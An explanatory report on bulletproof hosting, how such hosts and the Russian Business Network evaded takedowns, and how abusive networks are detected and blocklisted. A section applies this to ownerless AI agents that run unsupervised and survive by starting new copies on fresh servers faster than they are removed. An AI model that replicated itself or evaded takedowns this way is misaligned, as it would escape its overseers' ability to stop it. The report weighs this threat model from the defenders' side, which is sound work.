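# Bulletproof hosting, its takedowns, and what they imply for rogue AI agents

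## What keeps a server online and who can remove it

Bulletproof hosting companies rent out internet-connected computers (servers), as ordinary hosting companies do, but they knowingly let criminals use them for abuse and help those customers stay online despite complaints. The trade dates from the mid-2000s. In *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), the security firm Intel 471 lists several uses of bulletproof hosting, including command servers (which send orders to infected machines), pages that harvest passwords, sites where extortionists publish stolen files, and underground forums.

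Police and network operators have tried to take bulletproof hosts offline since at least 2007. Their record now interests people who worry about AI agents that keep running with nobody in charge of them, because an agent like that would also need a server. How well the same methods would work against such an agent depends on what keeps a server reachable and who supplies each part.

### From the rack outwards

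A server that hosts a fake bank login page, for example, sits in a rack in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and cables. The data centre's operator often owns only the building and rents out the rack space, which is called colocation. The operator can cut the power or unplug the cable within minutes. But it would lose the tenant's rent, might face a contract dispute, and could knock unrelated customers offline, since one physical machine can host dozens of virtual servers that belong to other people. Police with a warrant can seize the machine, which also secures whatever is on its disks.

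The hosting company is next in the chain, and it rents all or part of a machine to the person who put up the page. A customer with a dedicated machine controls all of its software, and a customer with a virtual private server (a slice that behaves like a whole computer) controls nearly all of it. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes shared hosting as many customers using one machine under restricted privileges. Web agencies and resellers may also stand between the end user and the firm with the hardware, and *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting firms respond to warnings about security holes, includes them. The hosting company can act more precisely than anyone else, because it can suspend one account and leave everything else running. It then loses one subscription and the time somebody spends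 reading the complaint. On a plan that sells for a few dollars a month, that staff time may well cost more than the rent brings in.

The server also needs an IP address, the number to which other machines send their traffic. A host gets a block of addresses from one of five regional internet registries, which allocate them under their own rules, or leases a block from a broker. Arnold (2026) wrote *Bulletproof Hosting* for Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of abusive networks. According to Arnold, the registries hand out newer IPv6 addresses in large quantities, but brokers matter because people who rent servers still expect an older IPv4 address, and every registry has a long waiting list for those. Whoever leased out a block, commonly 256 or more addresses, can take it back, which removes every server with an address in it. The broker then has to find a new tenant for addresses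 with a bad reputation.

A server is reachable only if other networks have a route to its address. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), networks that each have their own number and routing policy. Their routers exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The host's router announces to its neighbours that it can reach a block of addresses. Each neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own AS number to the path and passes it on, until routers across the world have a path to the host. No central authority approves these announcements. If they stop, the server keeps running but nobody can reach it. A network operator can also discard traffic to a single address, a practice called null-routing.

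A small host can let its data centre announce its IP addresses, while a larger one registers its own autonomous system (AS). According to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a joint guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, a host can obtain a new AS number within two to five business days and move its addresses to it.

Connections are harder to replace. The host's AS needs at least one upstream provider, a network that sells it transit (a connection to the rest of the internet). An upstream provider that stops accepting the host's announcements, which is loosely called depeering, loses one contract. The host goes offline only if every upstream provider does this, and its lawful customers then go offline along with the criminal ones. Most established data centres, as Arnold notes, offer their tenants a choice of several upstream providers. The regional registry can cancel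 the registration of the addresses or the AS number, but it carries no traffic, so the routes disappear only as other networks stop accepting them.

Finally, the website depends on its domain name, which lets victims reach the server without typing its numeric address. A registrar sells the name, and a separate domain registry (unrelated to the regional registries) runs the master list for each ending, such as .com. Either can suspend the name, and the registrar risks only a small yearly fee by doing so. The server stays up after a suspension, and the customer can buy another name. A customer who loses the server but keeps the name can point it at a new machine without most visitors noticing, so a takedown that removes a server may leave the website online.

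### One complaint, two hosts

Suppose the bank's security staff find the fake page. They look up the IP address behind the domain name, then search for it in WHOIS, the public record of who holds which addresses, and find a mailbox for abuse reports. They send the link, the time and a screenshot.

At an ordinary host, someone opens the reported page and confirms the complaint. The customer may also be a victim, since much of the criminal activity on hosting networks runs on legitimate customers' servers that intruders have broken into (Noroozian et al., 2016). In that case the host asks the customer to clean up the server, and suspends the account if they don't. Vigilant hosts often remove malicious content within hours of its discovery.

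If nobody answers, the bank writes one level up, to the firm that leased out the address, the data centre or the upstream provider. These suppliers have no contract with the phisher, and any action they take is likely to affect more than the phishing site, so they usually forward the complaint down the chain with a deadline. They have reason to enforce it because they want to protect the rest of their business. Spamhaus may put the networks of an address broker or carrier on its blocklist, a published list of addresses whose traffic subscribers refuse, if that firm repeatedly serves bulletproof hosts or ignores reports about them. Arnold calls such suppliers facilitators and reports that even the most stubborn eventually drop the customer. This is Spamhaus's account of its own work, and it gives no figures for how long this takes, though Arnold calls the process tedious.

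A bulletproof host will most likely ignore an abuse complaint. According to CISA and its partners, some hosts instead demand onerous documentation before they will consider a request, or use temporary mailboxes to handle complaints. The best inside evidence comes from MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica whose servers Dutch and Thai police seized in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyzes more than seven years of its records. MaxiDed had no network of its own and resold servers from legitimate providers. Those providers held the IP addresses, so they could cut off a server regardless of what MaxiDed had promised.

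In one support ticket, a customer reported that a server had stopped responding. The administrator replied that its address had been null-routed, that the server now had a new one, and that the customer should not abuse it. The customer then admitted to having run a command server and an attack tool on the machine and asked for a fresh operating system, which the administrator installed. In another ticket, the server was down because of abuse complaints. The administrator offered to switch it back on for an "abuse fee" of $300, and the customer objected to the price.

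The customer was therefore paying for a supplier who, on learning of the crime, helps the criminal. MaxiDed's abuse-tolerant packages cost 40 to 54 percent more than technically similar ordinary ones, but the servers could still be removed. Customers paid in advance and got no refund when the underlying provider shut a server down. Most took short leases and treated each server as disposable. Noroozian and colleagues thought "agile abuse enabler" was a better name for this kind of firm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025), says the word "bulletproof" is "pure marketing" because these services are as open to disruption as any other. Some of the bulletproof offers described in Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* have no uptime guarantee.

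### Which hosts count as bulletproof

Big hosts have more abuse than small ones because they have more customers for intruders to break into, so a large amount of abuse does not by itself make a host bulletproof. Noroozian and colleagues therefore proposed in 2016 to measure how often abuse occurs on a host's network separately from how long that abuse stays up. They consider the duration a better sign of the host's attitude, on a scale from vigilant through slow and negligent to bulletproof.

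Even so, response time alone cannot distinguish a negligent host from a bulletproof one. A negligent host leaves the fake page up because nobody reads the complaints, while a bulletproof host reads them and deliberately ignores them. Cheap hosts tend towards negligence because shared hosting is a competitive market with low margins, and security is an easy expense to cut. A privacy-minded host may look worse than either from outside, since it may take cryptocurrency, ask for no identity papers and refuse informal requests for customer data. It is still a lawful host if it obeys valid court orders and removes customers who attack other people.

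The missing element is proof of what the host knew, which is hard to get without seizing its records. *Privacy and Protection for Criminals* (Mahjoub and Brown, 2017) lists among the obstacles to a takedown that neither repeat offences nor advertising as a bulletproof host is enough to establish guilt. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026), a study of infrastructure advertisements on the messaging service Telegram, likewise treats "bulletproof" as a claim of resilience to complaints, police action or takedowns.

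Cloudflare, a large US company that relays traffic for other people's websites, is a borderline case. After a long-standing Russian bulletproof operator known as yalishanda dropped out of sight in April 2026, Intel 471 traced the customers' domains and found that 84 had moved to Cloudflare, more than to any other destination. Others had moved to Amazon, Akamai and DigitalOcean. Intel 471 warns against treating this as evidence that these companies knowingly support the trade, and on the definition used here they are not bulletproof hosts. They would become bulletproof hosts if they learned what a particular customer was doing and then helped that customer stay online. The distinction matters in practice because a complaint to Cloudflare about these domains has a fair chance of working.

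Bulletproof hosts are either monolithic or agile. A monolithic host runs its own network and address space, so its abuse is concentrated under one AS number, where outsiders can count it and upstream providers can cut the host off. An agile host resells servers from legitimate providers, so its abuse is spread thinly among those providers' lawful customers, and no single disconnection removes it.

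*CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) gives MaxiDed as an example of an agile host and CyberBunker, which began operating from a former NATO bunker in Germany in 2013, as a monolithic one. According to Arnold, most of today's bulletproof hosts avoid the monolithic model.

### An agent that nobody answers for

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, for example by writing code or placing orders. An ownerless agent keeps running with no person or organisation directing it or answering for it. The closest published concept, the "self-sovereign agent", is stricter. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works without human oversight, earns and spends its own funds, can restart itself on other machines, and changes its methods as conditions change. An ownerless agent need not have earned anything.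 For example, its owner may have died with six months of prepaid rent left on its server.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is about agents that keep running after their principals, the people who started them, are gone. It describes an arrangement in which an agent sells analysis or trades, collects the income in its own wallet and spends it on computing and storage, while the principal holds the owner keys and takes the surplus. Some of these agents run inside sealed hardware that prevents even the person who deployed them from reading their keys or inspecting their state. If the principal disappears, nothing in the arrangement requires the agent to stop.

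To keep going, an ownerless agent needs four things:

- A place to run inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. The agent can use a machine with suitable processors (for a large model, expensive ones) or buy the output from a company that runs the model, which can then close the account.
- Storage for its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Without a copy of the file, an agent that runs its own model cannot start again elsewhere. An agent that buys inference needs to store only its instructions, memory and keys, but depends on the seller.
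- A stable network address, at least if customers or other copies of the agent have to find it. An agent that only makes outgoing connections can put up with a changing address far better than a phishing site can.
- A means of payment. A cryptocurrency wallet answers to whoever holds its key and asks for no passport. The agent cannot easily hide behind a company instead: *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that under existing rules an "Orphan" AI cannot set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management.

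Qu and colleagues turn the last of these needs into a break-even condition. Over a given period, an agent funds itself if

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is its expected revenue and $C$ is everything it spends on inference, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would not rent much hardware. Money does not settle the matter in any case. An agent with a full wallet and a single server still stops when the host turns that server off. To get past this, the agent has to start new copies faster than other people remove them:

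$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}.$$

This inequality is the main reason to look at bulletproof hosting. Nobody has measured either rate for an ownerless agent at large, but people have spent nearly two decades removing servers whose users were determined to come back, and in some cases they recorded how many did and how fast. The complaint chain is also similar. Whoever wants the machine off has to turn to the next supplier up, because the person at the bottom of the chain either refuses to act, as at a bulletproof host, or doesn't exist, as with an ownerless agent.

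There are also good reasons to doubt the parallel. A bulletproof host has owners who want profit and fear prison, and several of the methods that work against it target those owners. Its customers can use small, cheap servers, but an agent with a large model cannot. Complaints also start with a victim. The bank in the example above knew where to write because somebody had copied its login page. A contributor to the forum discussion *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* expects police cybercrime units to play a part, but adds that a rogue AI might earn money legitimately, by freelancing or selling software, and would then be much harder to detect. If it also paid its bills on time, nobody would have a reason to look up its address.

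## The Russian Business Network and its dispersal in 2007

The Russian Business Network (RBN) of St Petersburg was one of the first bulletproof hosts to become known worldwide. It was a monolithic host whose network was AS40989. On 6 November 2007 that network dropped off the internet, reportedly because its upstream providers had disconnected it. Similar activity appeared on other networks within days, and British investigators never obtained a prosecution in Russia.

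### Customers, prices and connections

Much of what outsiders knew about RBN came from VeriSign, a US internet security company, and its research arm iDefense. European Sources Online's *A walk on the dark side in St Petersburg* (2007), a reprinted article by an Economist correspondent, draws on a confidential VeriSign report. RBN was not registered as a company, its senior people went by nicknames, and it did not advertise. Customers contacted it by instant message and paid in anonymous electronic cash. ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008) adds that RBN found clients through referrals, criminal chat rooms and its own scouts.

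iDefense put the price at about $600 a month for a dedicated server with protection from complaints, according to Singel (2007), in *Controversial Russian Web Hoster Says Critics Are Rogue, Greedy Xenophobe*. VeriSign found that the price depended on how many complaints a customer attracted, because complaints forced RBN into expensive countermeasures. MaxiDed's $300 "abuse fee" followed the same logic years later. A further allegation, that RBN extorted up to $2,000 a month from borderline sites for "protective Web services", comes from the anonymous blog RBNExploit, as Keizer (2008), in *Russian hosting network running a protection racket, researcher says*, reported.

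RBN's best-known customer was Rock Phish, a phishing operation that VeriSign estimated took $150 million in a year. After an Australian bank acted against Rock Phish in October 2006, criminals operating from RBN knocked the bank's homepage offline for three days. The UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA) said that at its peak RBN hosted about a third of the world's pay-per-view child pornography.

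The firmest technical evidence is in *AS40989* (2019), a study by the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malicious networks. The foundation compiled it in November 2007 and released it the following January. Its researchers ran malware in a closed test environment and recorded which servers each sample contacted. They analysed 2,859 samples that communicated with AS40989, including programs that steal banking passwords and programs that send spam. By number of distinct samples, RBN ranked tenth among 1,447 networks. That is high for one small network, but hard to reconcile with the claim, common in the press at the time, that RBN was behind most online crime. However, the number of samples doesn't measure how much crime a network supports, since one heavily used server can do more harm than many obscure ones. Even RBNExploit, which treated RBN as a global menace, called the figure of 60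 percent the "tabloid version".

Shadowserver's data also show that RBN's customers could keep the same command server for months, while other criminal groups regularly had to move theirs from one provider to the next. One password stealer reported to the same RBN server for almost four months, and another, from the Gozi family, used a single server for roughly nine months.

RBN had about 4,000 IP addresses. RIPE NCC, the regional internet registry for Europe, had allocated them in 2006 to a British front company, according to gpmacnews' *UK police smooth over rift with Internet registry* (2009). RIPE NCC had asked for legal documents and received ones that looked genuine.

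RBN relied on at least two upstream providers with operations in Britain, Tiscali and Connections 4 London (C4L), to connect to the rest of the internet. Security researcher David Bizeul produced the most detailed map of its business relations in a 70-page study, which he spent three months on and published on 20 November 2007. ITPro Today's *What Is the Russian Business Network?* (2007) reports that Bizeul found a cluster of hosting companies, internet providers and telecom firms around RBN, with links to companies that run exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. These firms seemed to act in unison, but this does not prove that RBN owned them all.

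RBN never acted on any takedown notice that Shadowserver sent. Its spokesman, who used the name Tim Jaret, told Wired that the company investigated complaints and dealt with violations of the law, but that most of iDefense's complaints came without proof. He accused Spamhaus of prejudice against Russian firms and of breaking its own rules for removing networks from its blocklist. Virus Bulletin's *Bulletproof hosting firm claims legitimacy* (2007) reports that RBN also talked of suing to get off a Spamhaus list. When Sean (2007) looked up the address of RBN's own website for *RBNNetwork*, a post for the security firm F-Secure, it resolved to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so it did not lead visitors to an RBN server.

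### The claim of political shelter

The same VeriSign report made public the claim that RBN had political protection. An investigator said RBN's operators "feel they are strongly politically protected" and "pay a huge amount of people". VeriSign knew the head of RBN only as "Flyman" and thought his uncle was a senior St Petersburg politician. The published account doesn't name the uncle or document any payment. Its main evidence is indirect. Western police had failed to get their Russian counterparts to pursue the case with any vigour, even though VeriSign had located RBN's servers.

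SOCA made a similar accusation in October 2009. Andy Auld, head of intelligence in its e-crime department, told a security conference that the agency strongly believed RBN had the local police, judiciary and government "firmly in its pocket", according to Silicon UK's *Russian Police And Internet Registry Accused Of Aiding Cybercrime*. Auld's account is stronger evidence than VeriSign's because SOCA had worked on the case with the FBI and with Dutch and German police, and had faced what he called "significant hurdles" in Russia. Still, SOCA experienced only the obstruction directly and inferred that corruption was the cause.

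Jaret rejected all the accusations against the company. He compared them to the Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons and called the critics' views "guesswork". We can learn little about the shelter from his denial of the crimes.

Lack of interest would also explain why Russian police did nothing. A Kaspersky representative suggested at the time that RBN took care not to break local law, which made it hard for foreign agencies to persuade Russian police to act. ASIS International reported that Russian police had few resources and too few technically trained officers, and cited VeriSign analyst Kimberly Zenz as saying that Russian officials rarely regarded cybercrime as serious. Zenz also said that a criminal who kept a low profile and paid bribes was "completely protected". If she was right, RBN could have bribed local officials without having a political patron.

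Observers abroad can't tell whether an official ignored a request because he was paid to or because he didn't bother to answer it. Evidence of active protection would be a traceable payment, an order to drop a case, or a warning to the suspects. The closest evidence on record is a statement by Don Jackson of the security firm SecureWorks that an insider warned RBN two days before it lost its connection. But RBN was routing its traffic through Tiscali's data centre in London, so the insider may well have worked for a carrier or a Western agency.

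RBN's closure is also evidence against a powerful patron. ASIS International reports that Russian authorities eventually forced RBN to close, and quotes an unnamed American analyst in Russia who thought publicity had made it impossible for the government to tolerate RBN. If that is right, whatever protection RBN had was local or conditional. Bribery in St Petersburg seems likely, but the politically connected uncle remains an allegation.

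Two more recent cases, neither of them about ignoring foreign abuse complaints, suggest that Russian authorities will act against a host when they have a domestic offence to charge. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) reports that the authorities accused the founders of the hosting company Aéza of running a darknet drug market. Intel 471 found in court records that a Moscow court put yalishanda under house arrest in 2026 in a case about payment instruments and financial fraud.

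### October and November 2007

Security researchers had long known about RBN but mostly kept quiet. Shadowserver had considered exposing it, but other researchers objected. Shadowserver noticed attitudes changing around the end of August 2007, shortly before the first article on VeriSign's report appeared on 6 September.

On 13 October the Washington Post published an investigation by its reporter Brian Krebs, who then mapped the network in blog posts. Wired had interviewed Jaret by 17 October and published his second round of replies on the 22nd. Microsoft's blog post *Russian Business Network* welcomed the press coverage but warned that if the big carriers blocked RBN's networks, RBN would move. The post favored jailing the operators, which required Russian police.

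Tiscali cut its connection to RBN soon after the Post's story, at SOCA's prompting according to Jackson. According to Matt Richard of iDefense in SC Magazine's *Is this the end of the Russian Business Network?*, C4L also stopped carrying RBN's traffic in the week of 5 November, which left RBN with no route to the rest of the internet. Neither company confirmed cutting RBN off. A Tiscali spokeswoman said the company was checking whether a subsidiary had had an agreement with RBN, and a C4L salesman had never heard of RBN. Richard said carriers pay little attention to what their customers transmit but "care when they get in the news".

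Publicity could have this effect because RBN had a single network that a newspaper could name. Journalists would probably have much less to identify if an ownerless agent ran on a server rented from an ordinary host.

The network disappeared on Tuesday 6 November, at about 21:00 UTC (midnight in St Petersburg) by Shadowserver's account. Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro noticed six hours later, around 7 p.m. Pacific time, according to Dark Reading. By 8 November no routes to RBN's addresses remained, eWEEK reported.

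The blog RBNExploit disputed this, listing several address ranges as withdrawn and three others as still active. It seems to have misread the notation. The withdrawn block 81.95.144.0/22 runs from 81.95.144.0 to 81.95.147.255, which includes every address the blog gave as an example of a surviving server.

Paul Ferguson, a network architect at Trend Micro, soon reported activity "strikingly similar" to RBN's on Chinese and Taiwanese address blocks registered shortly before the shutdown. In the fuller text of the eWEEK report that izumi (2007) forwarded to a mailing list, Ferguson said that hacked web pages led visitors to domains on the new addresses, and that those domains shared name servers and attack software with RBN's old ones. This is good evidence that some of the same criminals were still at work, but weaker evidence that the same people ran the hosting, because customers can take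 their domains and software with them. iDefense couldn't tell whether it was looking at RBN or a copycat. Richard Cox of Spamhaus was more certain, and said RBN was replacing everything that outsiders could see. On 9 November Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) reported that many of the old operations were now coming from China, and that Turkey and Taiwan were said to host similar content.

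According to Jackson, RBN registered a block of addresses in a Chinese network and was quickly back online, but that network was shut down shortly afterwards and RBN moved to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India and elsewhere. Auld said instead that SOCA closed the fallback systems before RBN could migrate to them. (Silicon UK dates this to November 2008, probably a slip for 2007.) Jackson's version fits better, at least for some customers, because Trend Micro saw live attacks coming from the Chinese addresses.

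People also disagreed about whether RBN was forced out or left by choice. *Tracking the Russian Business Network (RBN)* (2007), a talk the blog RBNExploit gave at Cambridge that December, maintained that RBN had planned the move since May and that publicity had nothing to do with it. The new address blocks do show some preparation, but a host that expected to lose its carriers would prepare in the same way, so RBN may still have been forced out. RIPE NCC took back RBN's original addresses only in May 2008, six months after they had gone offline.

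### Later operations linked to RBN

RBNExploit (2007) thought the demise was fake. Shortly after the shutdown, it checked 57 websites that sold bogus anti-spyware programs, many of which it attributed to RBN. Only six were offline, and the core addresses had hardly changed. But most of the leading sites depended on a Californian company called Atrivo or Intercage, so cutting off AS40989 could hardly have removed them. The result shows that this fraud did not depend on the St Petersburg network, but it doesn't show how many of that network's own customers recovered.

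It is unclear whether Atrivo was a branch of RBN. RBNExploit called it a fundamental part of RBN since 2004, and Cox also thought the two were associated, but Atrivo's president told SC Magazine that he had never heard of RBN. In March 2007, Shadowserver had caught one malware sample fetching files from both networks, which shows that one criminal operation used both hosts but not that they had the same owner. The fake video-software sites RBNExploit cited don't show common ownership either. All 113 had used the registrar EstDomains, and the active ones were at Atrivo, but businesses with different owners can use the same supplier.

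The blog RBNExploit also described McColo, another American host, as RBN in the USA. Its most concrete evidence was that 76service, which sold access to data stolen by Gozi, had renamed itself 76Team and moved to a McColo address. This only connects McColo to a criminal business that the blog counted as part of RBN. For a later host called Real Host, the blog pointed to a domain that RBN had supposedly used before, but domains change hands easily.

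RBN's link to the Storm botnet, a large network of infected computers that sent spam, is better supported but more limited. Shadowserver found components of Storm's precursor, Tibs, on at least ten RBN servers. The people behind Tibs were therefore almost certainly RBN customers, but that doesn't mean RBN ran Storm.

Little evidence supports the suggestion by some writers that RBN was involved in the cyberattacks on Georgia during the war of August 2008. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) cites a book by Jeffrey Carr that names a different company, Innovation IT Solutions, as the host of StopGeorgia.ru, a site for organising the attacks.

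Auld said in 2009 that SOCA had information suggesting RBN was back in business under a slightly different model. That December, Ferguson (2009) wrote in *RBN and it's spin-offs* that RBN had spread to hosting facilities all over the world after attracting too much publicity. Neither named a successor company that investigators could have traced to the same owners.

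## Identifying abusive networks and listing them

Ranking networks by the total amount of abuse they host can make large networks look worse than small ones. Shadowserver ranked networks by malware samples in 2007 and placed RBN tenth, but some of the nine networks above it may simply have been bigger. The same problem arose with countries in 2013, when the security firm McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting command servers. A news organisation called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The Dutch hosting association replied that a country with so many servers was bound to rank high.

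A hosting company's raw count of phishing domains shows little about its own security efforts. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) matched a year of phishing reports to 45,358 hosting companies and found that size and type of business alone explained 84 percent of the variation in how many phishing domains each company had. Among 105 companies similar in those respects, the ones that charged more had less phishing. Most phishing sites are on hacked accounts, though, so these figures concern carelessness more than complicity, and a few dozen bulletproof hosts among 45,000 companies would barely affect them.

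### Abuse per address and time to removal

Dividing the abuse by the size of the network can correct for this, but size is hard to define. Noroozian and colleagues, whom the Dutch police had asked to identify the worst hosts in the country, tried three measures: all the IP addresses a network announces, only those that host websites, and the number of hosted domains. The first makes networks look less abusive if they use many of their addresses for something other than hosting. The second does the same for hosts that put thousands of websites on one address. Only seven of the twenty worst networks in the combined ranking were among the worst twenty on all three measures.

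Abuse rates are also unreliable for very small networks. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), a technical report for the European Commission, calculated abuse per 10,000 hosted domains for the second quarter of 2021. One network had the highest possible rate because its only domain was on a blocklist. SURF, which serves Dutch universities, had a rate of 6,132 for command servers, perhaps because security researchers run experiments on its network.

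Among larger networks, the one with the most phishing domains may not have the highest rate. Namecheap's network had the most, 19,649, but only 40 per 10,000. PT Jupiter Jala Arta, a much smaller host, had 1,573, or 1,115 per 10,000.

Neither figure measures uptime, the time that abuse stays online after somebody has reported it. In the Dutch data, uptime and the amount of abuse were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.38). In Bayer and colleagues' figures, the host Asiatech had 571 phishing domains per 10,000, nearly twenty times the rate of the larger Unified Layer. But phishing pages at Asiatech stayed up for an average of about three hours after they appeared on a blocklist, compared with more than three days at Unified Layer. Someone who looked only at rates would have started with one of the networks where phishing pages disappeared fastest. A page can also disappear because the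 phisher has moved on, so a short uptime doesn't always mean that the host acted quickly.

### FIRE

In *FIRE*, Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues (2009) combined size and uptime in a single score. They monitored 1,269 addresses of command servers, 1,161 servers that sent malware to visitors of infected web pages, and 12,149 addresses with phishing pages. Many of these were hacked machines that an honest host would soon clean, so the researchers ignored phishing servers that lasted less than three days and command servers that lasted less than four. They set no minimum for the malware servers, because criminals seldom put those with a host that might remove them.

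The score of a network $P$ is

$$M_P = 2^{-s_P/4}\,\bigl(n_1(P) + n_2(P) + n_3(P)\bigr),$$

where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the numbers of remaining bad addresses of each kind and $s_P$ is the number of blocks of 4,096 addresses that the network announces. The score therefore halves with every additional 16,384 addresses.

Here is how the measures compare for two invented hosts, a big cheap one and a small one:

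| | Big host | Small host |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses announced | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Addresses with reported abuse | 600 | 80 |
| Abusive addresses per 1,000 | 9.2 | 19.5 |
| Median uptime after a report | 1 day | 30 days |
| Abusive addresses that outlast FIRE's minimum | 60 | 70 |
| FIRE score | 3.8 | 58.9 |

The big host has more than seven times as much abuse as the small one and would top any list ranked by total abuse, but the small host has about twice as much per address. Once short-lived cases are excluded, the two have similar numbers of bad addresses, although the small host has only a sixteenth of the address space.

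The small host is clearly the one to investigate, though it may just have a single technician who reads the abuse mailbox once a month. The next step is to send it well-documented complaints and track what happens to the reported site. If the site goes down and comes back on another of the host's addresses, negligence is a poor explanation.

On 1 June 2009 FIRE scored 417 networks. Stone-Gross and colleagues checked the top ten against security blogs and lists from Shadowserver, Google and ZeusTracker (a project that tracked one family of password-stealing malware), and found each network in at least one of these sources. They could not calculate a detection rate or a false-positive rate because nobody had a reliable set of networks known to be rogue or honest. The matches are good evidence that the bad servers existed, but much weaker evidence that the operators knew about them. The top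 ten included LeaseWeb and OVH, two big commercial hosts with many lawful customers.

### Changes of upstream provider and ASwatch

FIRE works only after somebody has found the abuse. Routing data can avoid this requirement, because anyone can see which networks carry a host's traffic and when that changes. *Wide-area routing dynamics of malicious networks* (Konte and Feamster, 2011) found that malicious networks had more upstream providers than legitimate ones and changed them more often. The malicious networks also tended to announce blocks of addresses briefly and at long intervals.

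Some of these routing changes probably happen because the host has already been detected. *Re-wiring activity of malicious networks* (Konte and Feamster, 2012) cites Atrivo, whose upstream providers dropped it one after another before it went offline. A host in that position has to keep finding new carriers, which is part of why its routing looks suspicious.

*ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) describes a detector that uses only routing behaviour. At best, it identified 93 percent of malicious networks, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, quotes a longer comparison from the same study in *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper* (2015). ASwatch detected about 72 percent of the malicious networks observable over nearly three years, while CIRCL's own system, BGP Ranking, which relies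 on observed abuse, detected about 34 percent.

Even with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, most flagged networks would be legitimate, because almost all networks are. Suppose that 100 of 50,000 networks are bulletproof hosts. At its best, ASwatch would find 93 of them and wrongly flag about 2,500 others, so fewer than one in 25 flagged networks would be a bulletproof host. That is accurate enough to help decide which networks to investigate, but not nearly accurate enough to justify disconnecting one.

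Routing behaviour also reveals little when a host has stable upstream providers, and *CyberBunker 2.0* describes CyberBunker's as stable. Wagner, François and colleagues (2013) observed that networks hosting malware avoid depeering by hiding behind other networks. All of these methods score whole networks, so agile hosts, whose abuse is diluted, are even harder to identify, as an ownerless agent on one rented server would be.

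### What a listing does

Blocklists let operators refuse traffic from suspected networks. The main Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) contains single IP addresses and ranges that send spam, host malicious content, belong to hijacked address space or behave like a bulletproof host. It covers addresses that abusers control and those that appear to Spamhaus to be "made available for use by" abusers. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Spamhaus classes bulletproof hosting as a service that supports spam or malware, so a host can be listed even if none of its machines sends mail.

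Mail servers check the list through the domain name system. When another machine tries to deliver a message, the receiving server takes that machine's IP address, reverses the order of its four numbers, adds the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result. If the lookup returns an answer, the address is on the list, and the server refuses the message or treats it as probable spam. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't require a person to decide anything.

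Spamhaus also maintains a narrower list called DROP ("Don't Route Or Peer"), for networks that it believes professional criminals control entirely. Network operators load the list into their routers or firewalls and discard all traffic to and from those networks. An entire network is sometimes a plausible target for blocking. *Abnormally Malicious Autonomous Systems and Their Internet Connectivity* (Shue, Kalafut and Gupta, 2012) found networks with more than 80 percent of their address space on blocklists.

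An SBL listing often hurts honest customers first. Suppose an accountancy firm rents a mail server in a listed range, and its invoices start to bounce. The firm can't fix this, because somebody else's server caused the listing. It complains to the host and, if nothing changes, moves to another one. A phishing page in the same range can stay up and keep receiving visitors, since browsers do not normally check the SBL before opening a website. A host that depends on honest customers therefore has a strong reason to remove the phisher. A bulletproof host has few such customers to lose, and each one that leaves makes its network look worse in the rankings.

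### From the host to its suppliers

Most suppliers of bulletproof hosts also have honest customers, so Spamhaus extends its listings to the suppliers. According to the policy quoted in Egressif's *Reputation*, Spamhaus may list a network's own infrastructure, wider ranges of its addresses, or the entire network. The grounds include ignoring Spamhaus's notices for a long time, repeatedly letting removed spammers return, and showing a pattern of bulletproof hosting. Spamhaus also issues informational listings, which warn a network without blocking anything.

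Arnold explained in June 2026 that Spamhaus first lists a bulletproof host's own addresses, then turns to the host's address brokers and carriers, which are limited in number and hard for the host to do without. The larger brokers and carriers usually vet their customers, according to Arnold, although bulletproof hosts sometimes get in through poorly secured reseller schemes. These hosts more often find stable service with smaller intermediaries, some of which keep many legitimate customers as cover and take part in national associations of internet providers.

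The supplier's response helps Spamhaus tell a careless firm from a complicit one. A legitimate firm replies quickly, explains how the customer got in and says what it has done to prevent a repeat. A rogue broker may stall, or answer only after the customer has left. It may also give an oddly specific denial, such as that the customer no longer has access to "this network", which leaves open whether the customer has moved to another one.

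Some brokers lease the listed addresses to new, unsuspecting customers, apparently so that the harm to those customers will force Spamhaus to lift the listing. Others set up a decoy internet provider so they can keep the bulletproof host as a customer while hiding their main brand's involvement.

Arnold says that criminals have warned one another to avoid suppliers that Spamhaus has listed. As those suppliers drop out, bulletproof hosts gather at the few that remain, which makes new hosts easier to spot. For instance, a new provider that leases addresses from a known bad broker can lead investigators to a carrier they had not noticed. But Arnold acknowledges that this concentration also means a few careless or complicit suppliers are enough to keep the trade going.

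### Bystanders, errors and lawsuits

Escalation is meant to pressure a supplier, and much of the pressure comes from the supplier's innocent customers. Spamhaus calls it a last resort that it uses very rarely. When brokers have leased out listed addresses, Spamhaus blames the brokers. That seems fair, but the new customer's mail still bounces. The informational listings help only firms that read the warning and can act on it, so they can help a broker but not its customers.

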